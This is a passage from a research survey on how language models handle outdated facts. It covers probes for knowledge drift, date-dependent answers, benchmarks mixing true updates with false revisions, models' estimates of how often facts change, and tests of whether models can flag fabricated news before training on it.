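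The models' internal activations separate the two much better. Elbadry and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a model's activations. They report results as AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes for telling stale recalls from inventions scored between 0.89 and 0.995, with an average of 0.96. (The lowest figure is for Qwen 2.5, which produced only 18 stale recalls in total, and its confidence interval runs from 0.76 to 0.98.)

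A second set of probes predicted whether a fact had drifted. These scored 0.83 to 0.95, while methods based on confidence or on existing probes for truthfulness averaged at most 0.57. The year in the question could have accounted for part of these scores, because facts can drift only after the cutoff. The researchers therefore trained and tested the probes only on questions about later years, which lowered the scores by 0.07 on average. They also gave pairs of models with different cutoffs identical prompts about offices whose holders had changed between the two cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff had the higher drift score in at least 97.5% of comparisons.

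Elbadry and colleagues conclude that models represent whether a stored fact has expired. This is a strong reading, because a model normally cannot learn from its training data about changes that happened after the data end. The probes may instead detect something like the probability that a fact of that kind has changed, 1 − exp(−h·t), where h is the rate of change and t is the time since the cutoff. Football coaches change more often than company owners, and a question about 2026 is further past a 2022 cutoff than a 2024 cutoff. Restricting the questions to later years removes neither clue. Such a signal would still help in deciding when to look something up, but it would not show that any particular office had a new holder.

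### Old and new answers in the same model

A model may also have learned the new answer and still give the old one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, looked for such cases among 8,746 changes of office between 2010 and 2024. They compared the probabilities that four models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, gave to the old and new holders when asked an undated question and a dated one, such as "As of 2024, who was the head coach of…". They counted a conflict if the old name was more probable with the undated question and the new name was more probable with the dated one. As a sign that the model had learned the new name, they also required it to have an average log-probability of at least −3 per token, or about 5%.

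With undated questions, the models favoured the old name in 53% to 54% of all the changes, little more than the 50% expected from guessing. Conflicts made up between 4.1% and 10.3% of the changes that passed the 5% threshold. Llama 3.1 had the most conflicts, 596, or about an eighth of the cases where it favoured the old name. The experiment therefore shows that a model has sometimes learned the newer name even when it gives the old one, but it does not show that this is true of most outdated answers.

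Putting a short date such as "In 2024:" before the question reversed 61% to 81% of the conflicts. The researchers had selected cases that another dated wording already reversed, so these rates are less impressive than they sound. Telling models to answer with the most up-to-date fact reversed only 15% to 42%, so naming the date helps much more than asking for recent information.

A probe trained to find these conflicts automatically scored an AUROC of only 0.47 to 0.66. This does not contradict the better results for drift, because the drift probe had to identify facts that changed after the cutoff rather than facts for which the model had stored two answers. Another limitation is that Hossain and colleagues compared the probabilities of two names chosen in advance. When the models wrote freely, they often did not name a person, and none of the interventions reliably produced the new name.

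Phan and Nguyen tested written answers from models released up to late 2026 and found the same problem on a larger scale. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, so thousands of places changed province on one day. When the question mentioned this reform, 20 of the 67 models named the right new province at least half the time, and so counted as knowing about it. But 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers when the question did not mention the reform. Adding a phrase meaning "as of" with a month and year to the question raised that share to 100% for six models.

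The placement of the date also mattered. When twelve models received today's date in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) with step-by-step reasoning turned off, ten still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. With reasoning turned on and the date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone. Some of the newest models did better without help. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, gave only the new province in 52% of its answers to the plain question.

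An old answer can be reasonable here, because the questions named districts that the reform had abolished and could reasonably be read as asking about the old map. When the questions used the new place names instead, Opus 5.5 usually named the new province first, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

Adding a date made two models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, wrongly assign some places that had not changed province to a neighbouring one, which lowered their accuracy on these places by 18 to 21 points. A hint that things have changed can make a model revise facts that have stayed the same. Mentioning the reform raised MiniMax-M3's score on places that had changed province from 0% to 43%, although the model had shown no knowledge of the reform. It was probably guessing which provinces had merged.

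### What year models take it to be

One possible reason models give outdated answers is that the year they treat as current lags behind their training data. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) estimated that year in several ways.

The simplest test uses grammar. After "In 1960 there", a model should predict "was", and after a year in the future it should predict "will" or "is". The model's estimated current year is the first year for which the past tense is less likely than the present and future tenses combined. Across 13 models without instruction training, this estimate differed from the data cutoff by 0.85 years on average.

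The models' answers to factual questions implied a much earlier date. The researchers asked two sizes of OLMo 2, an open model with a cutoff at the end of 2023, about the most recent instance of 18 recurring events. For example, a model that names Pyeongchang as the latest Winter Olympics host is answering as though it were between 2018 and early 2022. Before instruction training, the models gave the current answer to only 4% of the prompts, a real but older answer to 81%, and an invented one to 15%. After instruction training, they refused 54% of the prompts, but the answers they gave were closer to the cutoff.

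A model's predictions can therefore have up-to-date grammar but facts that are several years old. This is likely because text about older events has had more time to accumulate, much as there are more documents about an old officeholder than about a successor. Phan and Nguyen suggest this explanation for the old map of Vietnam, though they did not examine the training data.

A model's correct answer about the date is weak evidence that it will use that date elsewhere. When the year in the system prompt was changed, a version of OLMo 2 trained with the year in its system prompt correctly answered "What year is it?" for 94.6% of the years tested, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched the stated year in only 1.7% of cases. This is consistent with the Vietnamese test, where putting dates in system prompts produced poor results.

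A system whose estimate of the current date is too early also underestimates the chance that its old answers are outdated. Suppose the holder of an office changes at a rate of 0.2 per year and the stored answer is three years old. The chance that the holder has changed is 45%, but a system that counted only one year would calculate 18%.

### What a good score means

A model that scores well on dated questions has learned a timeline, but it may not give the latest entry when someone asks without a date. Its answer can also depend on the format of the question. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) surveys newer tests, including evolveQA, which uses dated reports from cloud-computing companies and the World Health Organization. According to the survey, models often gave outdated answers in their own words after choosing the current answer from a list.

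The mix of changed and unchanged facts also affects the score. EvolvingQA, introduced in *Carpe Diem* (2023), tests models during continual pretraining and has 23,283 questions with changed answers and 49,504 with unchanged ones. A model that was never updated could get 68% of these questions right by repeating what it had already learned, so testers should report the two groups separately. *StaleBench* (2026), which reuses TempLAMA's facts to test the memories of AI agents, warns against treating a good result as certification that a system's information is current.

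The most serious gap in these tests is the lack of false revisions. TempLAMA, TemporalWiki and the tests by Elbadry, Hossain and Phan and their colleagues contain only real timelines. FreshQA has some questions with false premises, which a model should challenge, but these do not test what it learns from a false document. Phan and Nguyen also gave models old and new passages to read, but every passage had been true at its date. A model that believed every document it read could therefore get full marks on the changed facts, and also on the unchanged ones, because no document in these tests contains a false claim about those.

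Two medical tests come closer. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) uses 1,709 changes to clinical guidelines. All of these changes are genuine, though some resemble corrections because new evidence can show that earlier advice was always wrong. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) describes an earlier test in which models had to reject invented advice placed in the prompt. The invented advice stood in for an outdated version, so a model could pass by always preferring the newer advice. A model that did this would also accept false revisions, which are presented as newer.

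### A paired test

A better test would mix true updates, corrections and false revisions that look alike. The table uses examples from earlier sections to show what a model should do with each type.

| New text | Kind | Answer about today | Answer about the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujimori has taken office as president of Peru | True update | Change | Keep |
| Sanchez has taken office as president of Peru | False revision | Do not adopt | Keep |
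| Census returns put the Civil War dead at 698,000 | Correction | Change | Change |
| Obama's birthplace was in Kenya | False revision | Keep | Keep |

The two texts about Peru could be identical except for the name. One copy of the model would train on the Fujimori version and a second copy on the Sanchez version. For another country, the first copy would get the false text and the second the true one. The testers could then compare the effects of true and false text about the same office, and neither copy could do well by learning that certain topics or phrases are suspicious. The testers would also question the model before training, in case it already knew the result.

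The texts must differ in more than the name, though, or the model could only guess who was more likely to win. Testers should therefore vary the evidence separately from the wording. Some claims might appear in several independent reports with dates and named sources, and others in many copies of a single page. A model that weighs evidence should distinguish true claims from false ones better as the evidence improves, whereas the copies would mislead a model that counts documents.

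Wikidata's edit history could supply examples for these tests. *WiDiff* (Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2026) extracts the changes from this history and notes that they include real-world events, corrections of errors and vandalism. The history does not label changes by type, but the way they are edited can help distinguish them. An editor recording a true update will often add a new value and give the old one an end date, while one correcting an error may replace the old value or mark it as deprecated. Other editors usually undo vandalism. People would still need to check each case, since many statements have no dates.

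After training, the testers would ask each question with and without a date and let the model answer in its own words. Otherwise they might mistake an update the model had learned but did not use for one it had missed. They would report how often the model adopted the claims in each kind of text. The figures below are invented to show how the scores would work.

| Model | True updates adopted | Corrections adopted | False revisions adopted | True updates minus false revisions |
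|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Never changes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Adopts half at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Weighs evidence | 80% | 60% | 10% | 70 |

Existing tests measure something like the first column, where the model that believes everything scores higher than the one that weighs evidence. The difference in the last column ranks the two correctly but weights both kinds of error equally. Suppose a missed update counts as 1 unit of harm and an absorbed falsehood as 10. In a batch of 700 true updates and 300 false revisions, the model that weighs evidence misses 140 updates and absorbs 30 falsehoods, for a total harm of 440. The total is 700 for a model that never changes and 3,000 for one that believes everything. With 500 of each, weighing evidence results in a harm of 600, compared with 500 for never changing. A developer would therefore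 need the separate rates and an estimate of how much of the incoming text is false to decide whether a model with these abilities should learn from it at all.

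## Whether models can tell changing facts from stable ones

In the theory of belief set out earlier, the evidence needed to accept a new answer depends on how likely the fact is to change. One good report can be enough to accept a new officeholder if the previous one was last confirmed a year ago, but accepting a different birthplace for a famous person may take three independent reports. To apply this rule to millions of facts, a developer needs to estimate how likely each one is to change. Language models might provide these estimates, since their training text includes many reports of presidents leaving office and very few of birthplaces changing.

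### Signs of changeability inside models

In *MULAN*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) tested whether six open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, can tell changing facts from stable ones. Their dataset, MuLan, covers 35 relations from Wikidata, with up to 1,500 well-known subjects for each.

| Class | Relations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, one answer | 12 | Place of birth, native language |
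| Stable, several answers | 10 | Neighbouring countries, instruments played |
| Changing | 13 | Head of government, sports team |

Stable facts with several answers, such as which countries border Chile, serve as a control. Training software shuffles documents, so those that place the footballer Gianluigi Buffon at Juventus and those that place him at Paris Saint-Germain appear in no particular order, much like those that name Argentina or Peru as a neighbour of Chile. If models treated changing facts differently only because the training text gives more than one answer, they should treat Chile's neighbours the same way.

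Fierro and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to the first token of its answer. For Llama 2, this averaged 0.55 for stable facts with one answer, 0.41 for stable facts with several and 0.28 for changing facts. The other five models showed the same order. But the models were also much less accurate on changing facts, and the changing facts in the MuLan benchmark concern less well known subjects, which have Wikipedia pages in 65 languages on average, compared with 87 and 103 for the two stable classes. Some of the low confidence may therefore reflect poor knowledge of the subject rather than an ability to tell that the fact changes.

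Linear probes gave stronger evidence. The researchers trained them to separate changing facts from stable ones using a model's activations, then tested them on relations that were not in the training data, such as record labels and places of residence. A probe therefore could not succeed just by memorising that coaches change. The probes were 74% to 89% accurate, depending on the model and on which stable class was the comparison. A classifier that used only the words of the question templates was 60% to 64% accurate.

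The type of answer may explain part of this result. Seven of the 13 changing relations have people as answers, such as coaches and chairpersons, while the stable relations mostly have answers such as places and languages. By a rough count, a probe that detected only whether the answer was a person would classify about 70% of the test relations correctly. Every probe did better than that, so they probably detected something more, but 13 to 15 test relations is a small sample to generalise from. Some of the labels are also doubtful. MuLan counts a company's headquarters as stable and used this relation to train the probes, although companies sometimes move, as Roku did in 2019.

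### Which facts give way to a prompt

If a model represents changing facts differently, it might also update them more easily. To test this, Fierro and colleagues chose facts that each model had answered correctly and confidently, and replaced the true answer with another answer from the same relation. Each prompt consisted of "Imagine that", the altered fact, and the beginning of a sentence for the model to complete. An update succeeded if the model gave the new answer.

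| Model | Stable, one answer | Stable, several answers | Changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 71.8% | 65.0% | 58.8% |
| Alpaca | 73.4% | 86.2% | 84.5% |
| Llama 2 | 56.6% | 65.4% | 72.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 39.7% | 39.3% | 52.6% |
| Falcon | 44.9% | 38.2% | 61.0% |
| Falcon Instruct | 30.2% | 33.1% | 52.8% |

Four of the models dropped facts that change over time more readily than either kind of stable fact. The original LLaMA did the reverse. Some samples were small, with 136 examples for Falcon and 177 for LLaMA, compared with 2,138 for Llama 2 Chat.

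These rates measure how readily a model changes its answer, so a high rate is not a sign of good judgement. The program drew the replacement answers at random, so the new coach of a football club might be anyone who coached some other team, and the prompt gave no source, date or reason to believe the claim. The word "imagine" also encourages a model to go along with the claim. Every success in the table is a case where the model first answered correctly and then repeated a false answer. A model that readily accepts a new coach from this prompt would accept both true and false updates.

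### The opposite result

In the same year, a test from Augenstein's group suggested the opposite. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,500 questions about stable facts, 2,495 about changing facts and 694 about disputed ones. It pairs each stable or changing question with a real Wikipedia passage and a copy in which a similar name replaces the true answer. For example, the altered copy of a passage about the film *Titanic* might name a different producer.

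Their main metric, the Coherent Persuasion score, measures how much a passage changes a model's answers. The model answers a question ten times without the passage and ten times with it. A second model groups the answers by meaning, so that a change of wording alone does not count as a different answer. For each group, the program averages the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens while writing those answers. The score is the mean distance between these averages across every pairing of a group without the passage and a group with it. A high score means the passage changed the output a lot, though not necessarily towards the answer in the passage.

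Marjanović and colleagues also counted how often a model switched to the passage's answer. Llama 2 switched in 78% of cases with stable facts and 61% of cases with changing facts. The figures were 71% and 52% for Mistral, and 61% and 45% for Qwen2. Persuasion scores were also higher for stable facts, but by much less (6.87 against 6.59 for Llama 2). Among the changing facts, those with more Wikidata edits tended to have lower persuasion scores, with a correlation of −0.27. The score was almost unrelated to how much a model's answers varied in meaning before it saw the passage.

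According to the paper, retrieval may therefore struggle with the facts that most often need updating. If so, a developer who relies on supplied documents would see the model miss more updates about who holds an office than about where someone was born, even though facts about office holders need updating more often.

### What happened when other researchers repeated both tests

In *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) tried to explain the disagreement. They first repeated each test with its own data and measure, using all three of DynamicQA's models and four of MuLan's six. They reproduced both original results.

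They then applied each dataset's measure to the other dataset. To use the persuasion score on MuLan's facts, they had to replace the bare "Imagine that" prompts with passages. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote these in the style of Wikipedia, and another model removed those that did not clearly support the intended fact. To use MuLan's measure on DynamicQA, they rewrote its questions as sentences to complete.

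| Facts | Measure | Are changing facts easier to shift than stable ones with one answer? |
|---|---|---|
| MuLan | Update success | Yes, in all four models |
| MuLan | Persuasion score | Yes, in all three models |
| DynamicQA | Persuasion score | No, harder in all three models |
| DynamicQA | Update success | Harder in three models, almost level in the fourth |

MuLan's result held when tested with a different measure, but not when tested on different facts. Dey and colleagues consider the results in the last row mixed, because other parts of DynamicQA's pattern also disappeared in that test. Only two of the four models were less accurate on the changing facts, and all four were slightly more confident about them, which could itself make the models' answers harder to change.

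The choice of facts seems to account for most of the disagreement. DynamicQA labelled a fact as changing if Wikidata's record of it had more than one edit. Of its 2,495 "temporal" facts, 1,369 had an edit count of only two. An edit may only have corrected a mistake, added a synonym or clarified which of two people with the same name was meant. DynamicQA also used the same relations for changing and stable facts, including the director of a film, which does not change once the film is finished. In the terms of the earlier calculation, the number of edits reflects both *h*, the rate at which the world changes, and *e*, the chance that the recorded answer was wrong all along.

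The two tests also differed in how much the models already knew. Dey and colleagues found that, in the test without a passage, DynamicQA's code had also compared the models' answers with the false replacements. After they corrected this, Llama 2 answered 23% of the stable questions and 18% of the changing ones correctly without a passage. Most of DynamicQA's passages therefore contradicted a wrong answer or a guess, while MuLan challenged only answers that a model had got right with high confidence.

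Finally, the researchers repeated the tests with three sizes of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The update success rates on MuLan were as follows.

| Size of Gemma 3 | Stable, one answer | Stable, several answers | Changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 69.4% | 46.2% | 68.7% |
| 4 billion | 37.7% | 24.4% | 47.4% |
| 12 billion | 43.8% | 32.1% | 43.7% |

The middle-sized model was the only one in which changing facts were clearly easier to overwrite than stable facts with one answer. Dey and colleagues describe changing facts as harder to update in the smallest and largest models, but the differences are 0.7 and 0.1 percentage points, so it is safer to treat the two kinds of fact as equally hard to update in those models. Changing facts were easier to overwrite than stable facts with several answers at every model size. DynamicQA's pattern, by contrast, was the same in all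 three models.

Pliability is thus a poor guide to whether a model distinguishes changing facts from stable ones, and it may be even less useful for newer models. In one setting of *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), Claude followed a false answer in the supplied text 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 97.6%. Rates this high leave no room for a difference between birthplaces and offices to show. The same paper found that models resisted false text about famous facts more than about obscure ones, which is another reason for caution about comparisons in which the stable facts are also better known.

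### Asking whether an answer will last

A more direct approach is to ask a model whether the answer to a question will change. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) did this in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, using questions people had asked a chat assistant. Linguists labelled each question's answer as lasting or changeable, and the researchers tested twelve models on 1,270 of the questions in seven languages.

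Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters did best of the twelve models, with an F-measure of 0.875, compared with 0.637 for random guessing. GPT-4.1 scored 0.807. A small classifier that the researchers trained for this task scored higher than any of them, at 0.906. The models' uncertainty about their answers was a much weaker indicator of changeability, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.35. This fits MuLan's finding that models are less confident about changing facts, but it also shows that a developer would do better to ask a model directly whether a fact changes than to infer it from the model's confidence.

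A classifier trained on MuLan's labels scored 0.34, far below random guessing. Pletenev and colleagues suspect that the labels are too simple, since MuLan assigns one label to a whole relation and counts sister cities, for instance, as stable. Real questions also depend on details a relation leaves out. The number of books Stephen King has written can rise while he is alive, but the number for a dead author is stable. To classify such a question, a system must first know whether the author is alive, which can also change.

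Labeling a fact as changeable or not doesn't show how often it changes. Football coaches and monarchs are both replaced, but coaches usually much sooner. In an early attempt to predict how long facts stay true, Zhang and Choi trained small models on the lengths of past terms and tenures in Wikidata and on phrases about duration in news articles (*Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, 2023). The models predicted the duration of 65% of changing facts to within three years, compared with 11% when always guessing the average. Some of the other predictions were far off, and the average error was more than eight years.

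Zhang and Choi then used the predictions to reduce a question-answering system's confidence in old answers. For example, a system with three-year-old data should have less confidence in an answer of a kind that usually lasts two years. The test was demanding because 48% of the answers had changed between 2018 and 2021. The adjustment reduced the gap between the systems' stated confidence and their actual accuracy by 50% to 60%. This method treats each fact according to how long it lasts, but it only helps identify old answers that may be out of date and does not help a system judge new ones.

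### When the rate itself changes

Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, asked for finer estimates. Their dataset, RecencyQA, sorts 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer is expected to change, from "within an hour" to "never". It also records whether the expected time depends on circumstances. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games, but not for years between them.

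Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters chose the exact class most often, for 52% of the questions, after seeing a few examples. Its answer was within one class of the correct one 79% of the time, and another model reached 81% when prompted to reason step by step. Models can thus put facts in roughly the right order but often miss the exact class.

They were much worse at adjusting to circumstances. For questions whose rate of change varies, the researchers supplied two short contexts that called for different classes, such as one during the Olympics and one between Games. Gemma was right for 47% of the questions in the first context and 45% in the second, but for only 14.8% in both. If its successes in the two contexts had been independent, that figure would have been about 21%, so it seems to have tended towards the same class whatever the context. This matters because timing can be strong evidence,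 as in the earlier example of a president with a fixed term.

RecencyQA's labels are estimates from a language model. Piryani and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 to classify each question 13 times and used the most common answer. When six students checked 240 of the questions, their majority answers matched the labels 76% of the time. If Llama's 13 answers varied, the procedure labelled the question as dependent on circumstances, even though the variation could have come from uncertainty in the model's output. A score of 52% therefore measures agreement with Llama's estimates of how fast answers change, and nobody checked those estimates against how long real answers had lasted.

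### Measuring change from records

Observed histories avoid this problem. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, uses how often recorded values change to estimate how long different kinds of facts last. The method separates how often a fact is recorded from how much its value differs between records. A patient's blood pressure appears thousands of times and soon goes out of date, while a genetic mutation may appear once and stay true for life. The method treats a second, identical reading as confirmation, and treats the old value as expired only when a meaningfully different one is recorded.

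Karhade fits the lifetimes with a Weibull distribution, which generalises the survival function used earlier:

P(changed by time *t*) = 1 − exp(−(*t*/τ)^κ)

Here τ sets the typical lifetime of a value, and κ sets how the risk of change varies with age. When κ is 1, the risk is constant and 1/τ is the change rate *h*. In records from 107 Wikipedia articles and 1,163 simulated patients, κ was below 1 for almost every kind of fact, so the longer a value had lasted, the less likely it was to change. Mixing short-lived and long-lived facts in one group can produce the same pattern, because the short-lived values disappear first. The one exception was chemotherapy drugs, which became more likely to change the longer a patient had taken them. In a test of finding current facts, a method that used one rate of ageing for everything did 18 times worse than one that ignored age, and learning separate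 rates recovered the loss.

A record of changing values still does not show why they changed. In such a record, as in DynamicQA's count of edits, a correction or vandalism can look like a change in the world. Wikidata's dated terms of office are a better source where they exist, because an end date for the previous holder shows that the earlier answer was once right.

Another possible source is a set of models trained on text from different years. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, used eight models with 4 billion parameters, identical in design, each trained on web pages collected in a single year from 2017 to 2024. For each of 16,239 test questions, they computed the average loss per token that each model assigned to the question together with its correct answer. The temporal variability score is the spread of these eight losses relative to their mean:

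score = standard deviation of the eight losses / mean of the eight losses

The score measures how much the probability of a fixed question and answer varies with the year of the training text. Su and colleagues state that it does not track changing answers. For example, one item with a high score says that a meteoroid becomes a meteorite when it hits a planet's surface, and one with a low score says that force causes a change in an object's speed. Neither fact changed between 2017 and 2024. Su and colleagues designed the score to study learning, and found that items with high scores improved faster late in training and ended up with higher accuracy in 34 of 36 comparisons.

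For a more relevant test, a developer could ask each of the same eight models who leads Peru and check whether the preferred answer changes from one president to the next, as it should for an office but not for a birthplace. However, the answers would lag because many pages collected in 2024 were written years earlier, and a false rumour that spread widely in one year could make a stable fact look as if it had changed.

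### Having the information and using it

A model may represent a fact as changeable and still answer as if it were fixed. *BlindToChange* (2026) describes a test by Wallat and colleagues in which models read statements that contradicted what they had stored. The models' reasoning mentioned that a fact might have changed when it had, and almost never did so for stable facts, but this reasoning rarely affected the final answer.

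In the experiments by Hossain and colleagues, a date in the question often brought out a newer officeholder's name. They copied a model's activations in one layer from the dated question into its processing of the undated one. At the most effective layer, this switched the preferred answer to the newer name in 72% to 85% of the conflicts they had identified. In those cases, the undated question had failed to put the model in the state that led to the newer name.

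A separate program can get round this by making the judgement first and then applying it. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) does this for conflicts between a model's memory and an outside database, using an adjustable prior in favour of the database. It recommends a higher setting for facts that change over time, because the system otherwise sometimes chooses an outdated memory. There is also some evidence that a deployed system treats changeable facts differently. When Pletenev and colleagues asked GPT-4o 400 questions, whether the answer could change predicted its decisions to search the web far better than any measure of uncertainty did. Next-token training does not include a judgement about whether a fact can change unless a developer adds one.

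### Setting a threshold for each fact

Current estimates of how likely a fact is to change are good enough to set a rough threshold. The table shows the effect of the same evidence under different assumptions, one year after the stored answer was last known to be right. As before, each independent report is 90 times as likely if the new answer is true as if it is false.

| The system treats the fact as | After one report | After two reports |
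|---|---|---|
| Stable, with a 0.01% chance of an old error | 0.9% | 45% |
| Changing, with *h* = 0.02 | 65% | 99.4% |
| Changing, with *h* = 0.2 | 95% | 99.9% |

If a developer requires a probability of 91%, a system that estimates a change rate of 0.02 when the true rate is 0.2 will wait for one more report than it needs. This delay is small for an office that newspapers cover widely. Errors of one or two classes, like those the models made on RecencyQA, are therefore tolerable for facts that do change.

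Mistaking a stable fact for a changing one is much more serious. A system that treated Obama's birthplace like an office with *h* = 0.2 would calculate a 95% chance that a single report that he was born in Kenya was right, when the correct figure is 0.9%. The classifier trained by Pletenev and colleagues makes this mistake twice as often as the opposite one. For example, it classed the area of Liechtenstein as likely to change. A developer could reduce the risk by treating a fact as changing only when there is evidence that it changes, such as a Wikidata record with several dated holders, and by requiring more reports before updating any other fact.

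Accurately sorting facts into changing and stable ones would solve only part of the problem. Suppose again that 700 true updates and 300 false revisions contradict a model, and that 200 of the false revisions concern stable facts. A system accepts every new answer about facts it classifies as changing and rejects the rest. If it classifies 90% of both kinds correctly, it misses 70 true updates and accepts 110 false revisions, 90 of them about facts that do change. If a missed update again counts as 1 unit of harm and an accepted false revision as 10, the total is 1,170. That is much better than the 3,000 for accepting everything but worse than the 700 for never updating. Even with perfect classification, the total would be 1,000, because the system would still accept the 100 false revisions about changing facts.

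The remaining harm comes entirely from false claims about changing facts. Peru changes presidents often, so a report of a new president is more believable whether it names Fujimori, who won the election, or Sanchez, who lost it. A system needs evidence about the reports' sources or content to tell which report is true.

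## Experiments on how models judge news they cannot check

A developer could show a model each new report before training on it and ask whether it is true. The model cannot look up events from after its knowledge cutoff, but it can judge the report by its plausibility and style. Researchers have tested this kind of judgement by putting texts in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Their results indicate how well a model could filter its own training data.

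### Following the prompt

The earliest experiments tested only whether a model answers from the prompt or from stored knowledge when the two disagree. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues took passages that supported a correct answer and replaced that answer with a different name. Models kept their stored answer 47% of the time, according to the summary in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*. In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave models fluent passages supporting answers that contradicted their own, and the models followed 96% of the passages. *Three Regimes* attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) also takes Xie's result to show how much coherent presentation matters.

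The rest of the prompt also affects how a model answers. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) reports that when Xie's team showed models evidence on both sides, the models tended to keep their stored answers. When Chen and colleagues supplied 50 to 100 passages in a 2022 study, models gave a memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time. In the experiments of *Task Matters*, models relied more on stored knowledge when the supplied text was less plausible.

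These studies measure how readily models follow a text rather than how well they judge it, as do the tests that asked models to imagine an altered fact.

### Calling real news fabricated

Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested judgement directly in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, using news from 2026. They studied forecasting systems, which retrieve news articles and use them to predict such things as share prices and election results. The researchers assembled 195 sets of five passages, each with one invented article and four genuine passages. Four models read every passage separately, with the date, and answered whether it was fabricated. The last column of the table divides the first rate by the second, which gives the likelihood ratio of a "fabricated" verdict.

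| Model | Invented articles called fabricated | Genuine passages called fabricated | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% | 1.5 |
| All four | 97.9% | 45.7% | 2.1 |

The models caught nearly all the invented articles, but only because they also suspected many genuine ones. A "fabricated" verdict roughly doubles the odds that an article is invented, a ratio of about 2, compared with 90 for the report of a new officeholder in the earlier calculation. If 5% of incoming articles are invented, an article judged "fabricated" still has only a 10% chance of being invented. A "not fabricated" verdict is much more informative. The models gave it to 2.1% of invented articles and 54.3% of genuine ones, so it divides the odds of invention by about 26 and lowers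 the 5% chance to 0.2%.

A filter built on these verdicts would therefore let through very little false text but discard a great deal of real news. If it worked equally well on the earlier batch of 700 true updates and 300 false revisions, it would discard about 320 of the true updates and let through about 6 of the false revisions. Counting a missed update as 1 unit of harm and an absorbed falsehood as 10, the total harm would be about 380. Never updating would score 700 and accepting everything 3,000, so even a crude filter is worth having when 30% of the contradicting text is false.

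When falsehoods are rare, the filter causes more harm than training on everything. In a batch of 990 true updates and 10 false revisions, training on everything causes 100 units of harm, while the filter causes about 455, nearly all of it from missed updates. The two approaches cause equal harm when about 4.5% of the text in a batch is false.

Zhang and Stadie also ran a filter of this kind inside a forecasting system with three of the models. It removed 99.7% of the invented articles, but also 34% of the genuine passages the system had retrieved and 47% of a separate set of genuine articles. On questions with no invented article, adding the filter changed 27% of the system's decisions. Rerunning the system without the filter changed 18%, so the filter caused only part of the 27%.

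The models could detect more than their yes-or-no answers suggest. When Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated, they picked the right one 94% of the time. Choosing at random among the passages they had called fabricated would have succeeded only about 41% of the time, if the verdicts on different passages were independent. The models therefore ranked the passages well but called too many of them fabricated. A developer might do better by asking the model to score each passage and then choosing the threshold, but Zhang and Stadie did not test this, and nobody can tell a model how many articles in a new web crawl are false. Language models also wrote all the invented articles, so the models may have relied partly on style. A person's honest mistake might be harder to spot.

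The researchers tested whether the models already knew the news by asking them about 20 dated events from 2026, and every model answered "unknown" to all 20. Such denials are weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that denied knowing of any event from November 2023 onwards, but gave details of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month once the prompt mentioned a November 2023 cutoff. But hidden knowledge would have made genuine news easier to recognise, so it cannot explain why the models called so much of it fabricated.

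Models rarely applied this suspicion unless someone asked for it. When they were asked to forecast, an invented article reversed 82% of the stock forecasts and 74% of the prediction-market forecasts that had pointed the other way. Repeating a stock forecast without the article reversed 17%. The models questioned the invented event in their written reasons in only 4% to 6% of cases. In one system, a supervising model reviewed the work of ten others, and in 29% of runs it noted that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. The theory of testimony recommends this kind of evidence, but the supervisor could override the average forecast only when its confidence was high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. A developer who wants a model's doubts to affect training would likewise have to build in a step that acts on them.

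### False alarms by topic

A filter that discards half of the real news articles at random would delay many updates, but most important events appear in several articles, and some of those would get through. The loss is more serious if the filter wrongly discards certain kinds of news more often than others.

Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four models 1,421 real articles about celebrities and 379 real articles about topics such as politics and crime. All came from GossipCop, a dataset published in 2020. DeepSeek-V3.2 called 17.5% of the entertainment articles fake and 7.4% of the others. For GPT-5.2, the rates were 20.9% and 12.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash called only about 1% of either kind fake.

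Celebrity news contains many true updates, because marriages, divorces and deaths change the answers to questions about people. Lai notes that the entertainment site TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death in 2009 almost an hour before the television networks confirmed it. A filter with this bias would tend to reject the earliest reports of such changes.

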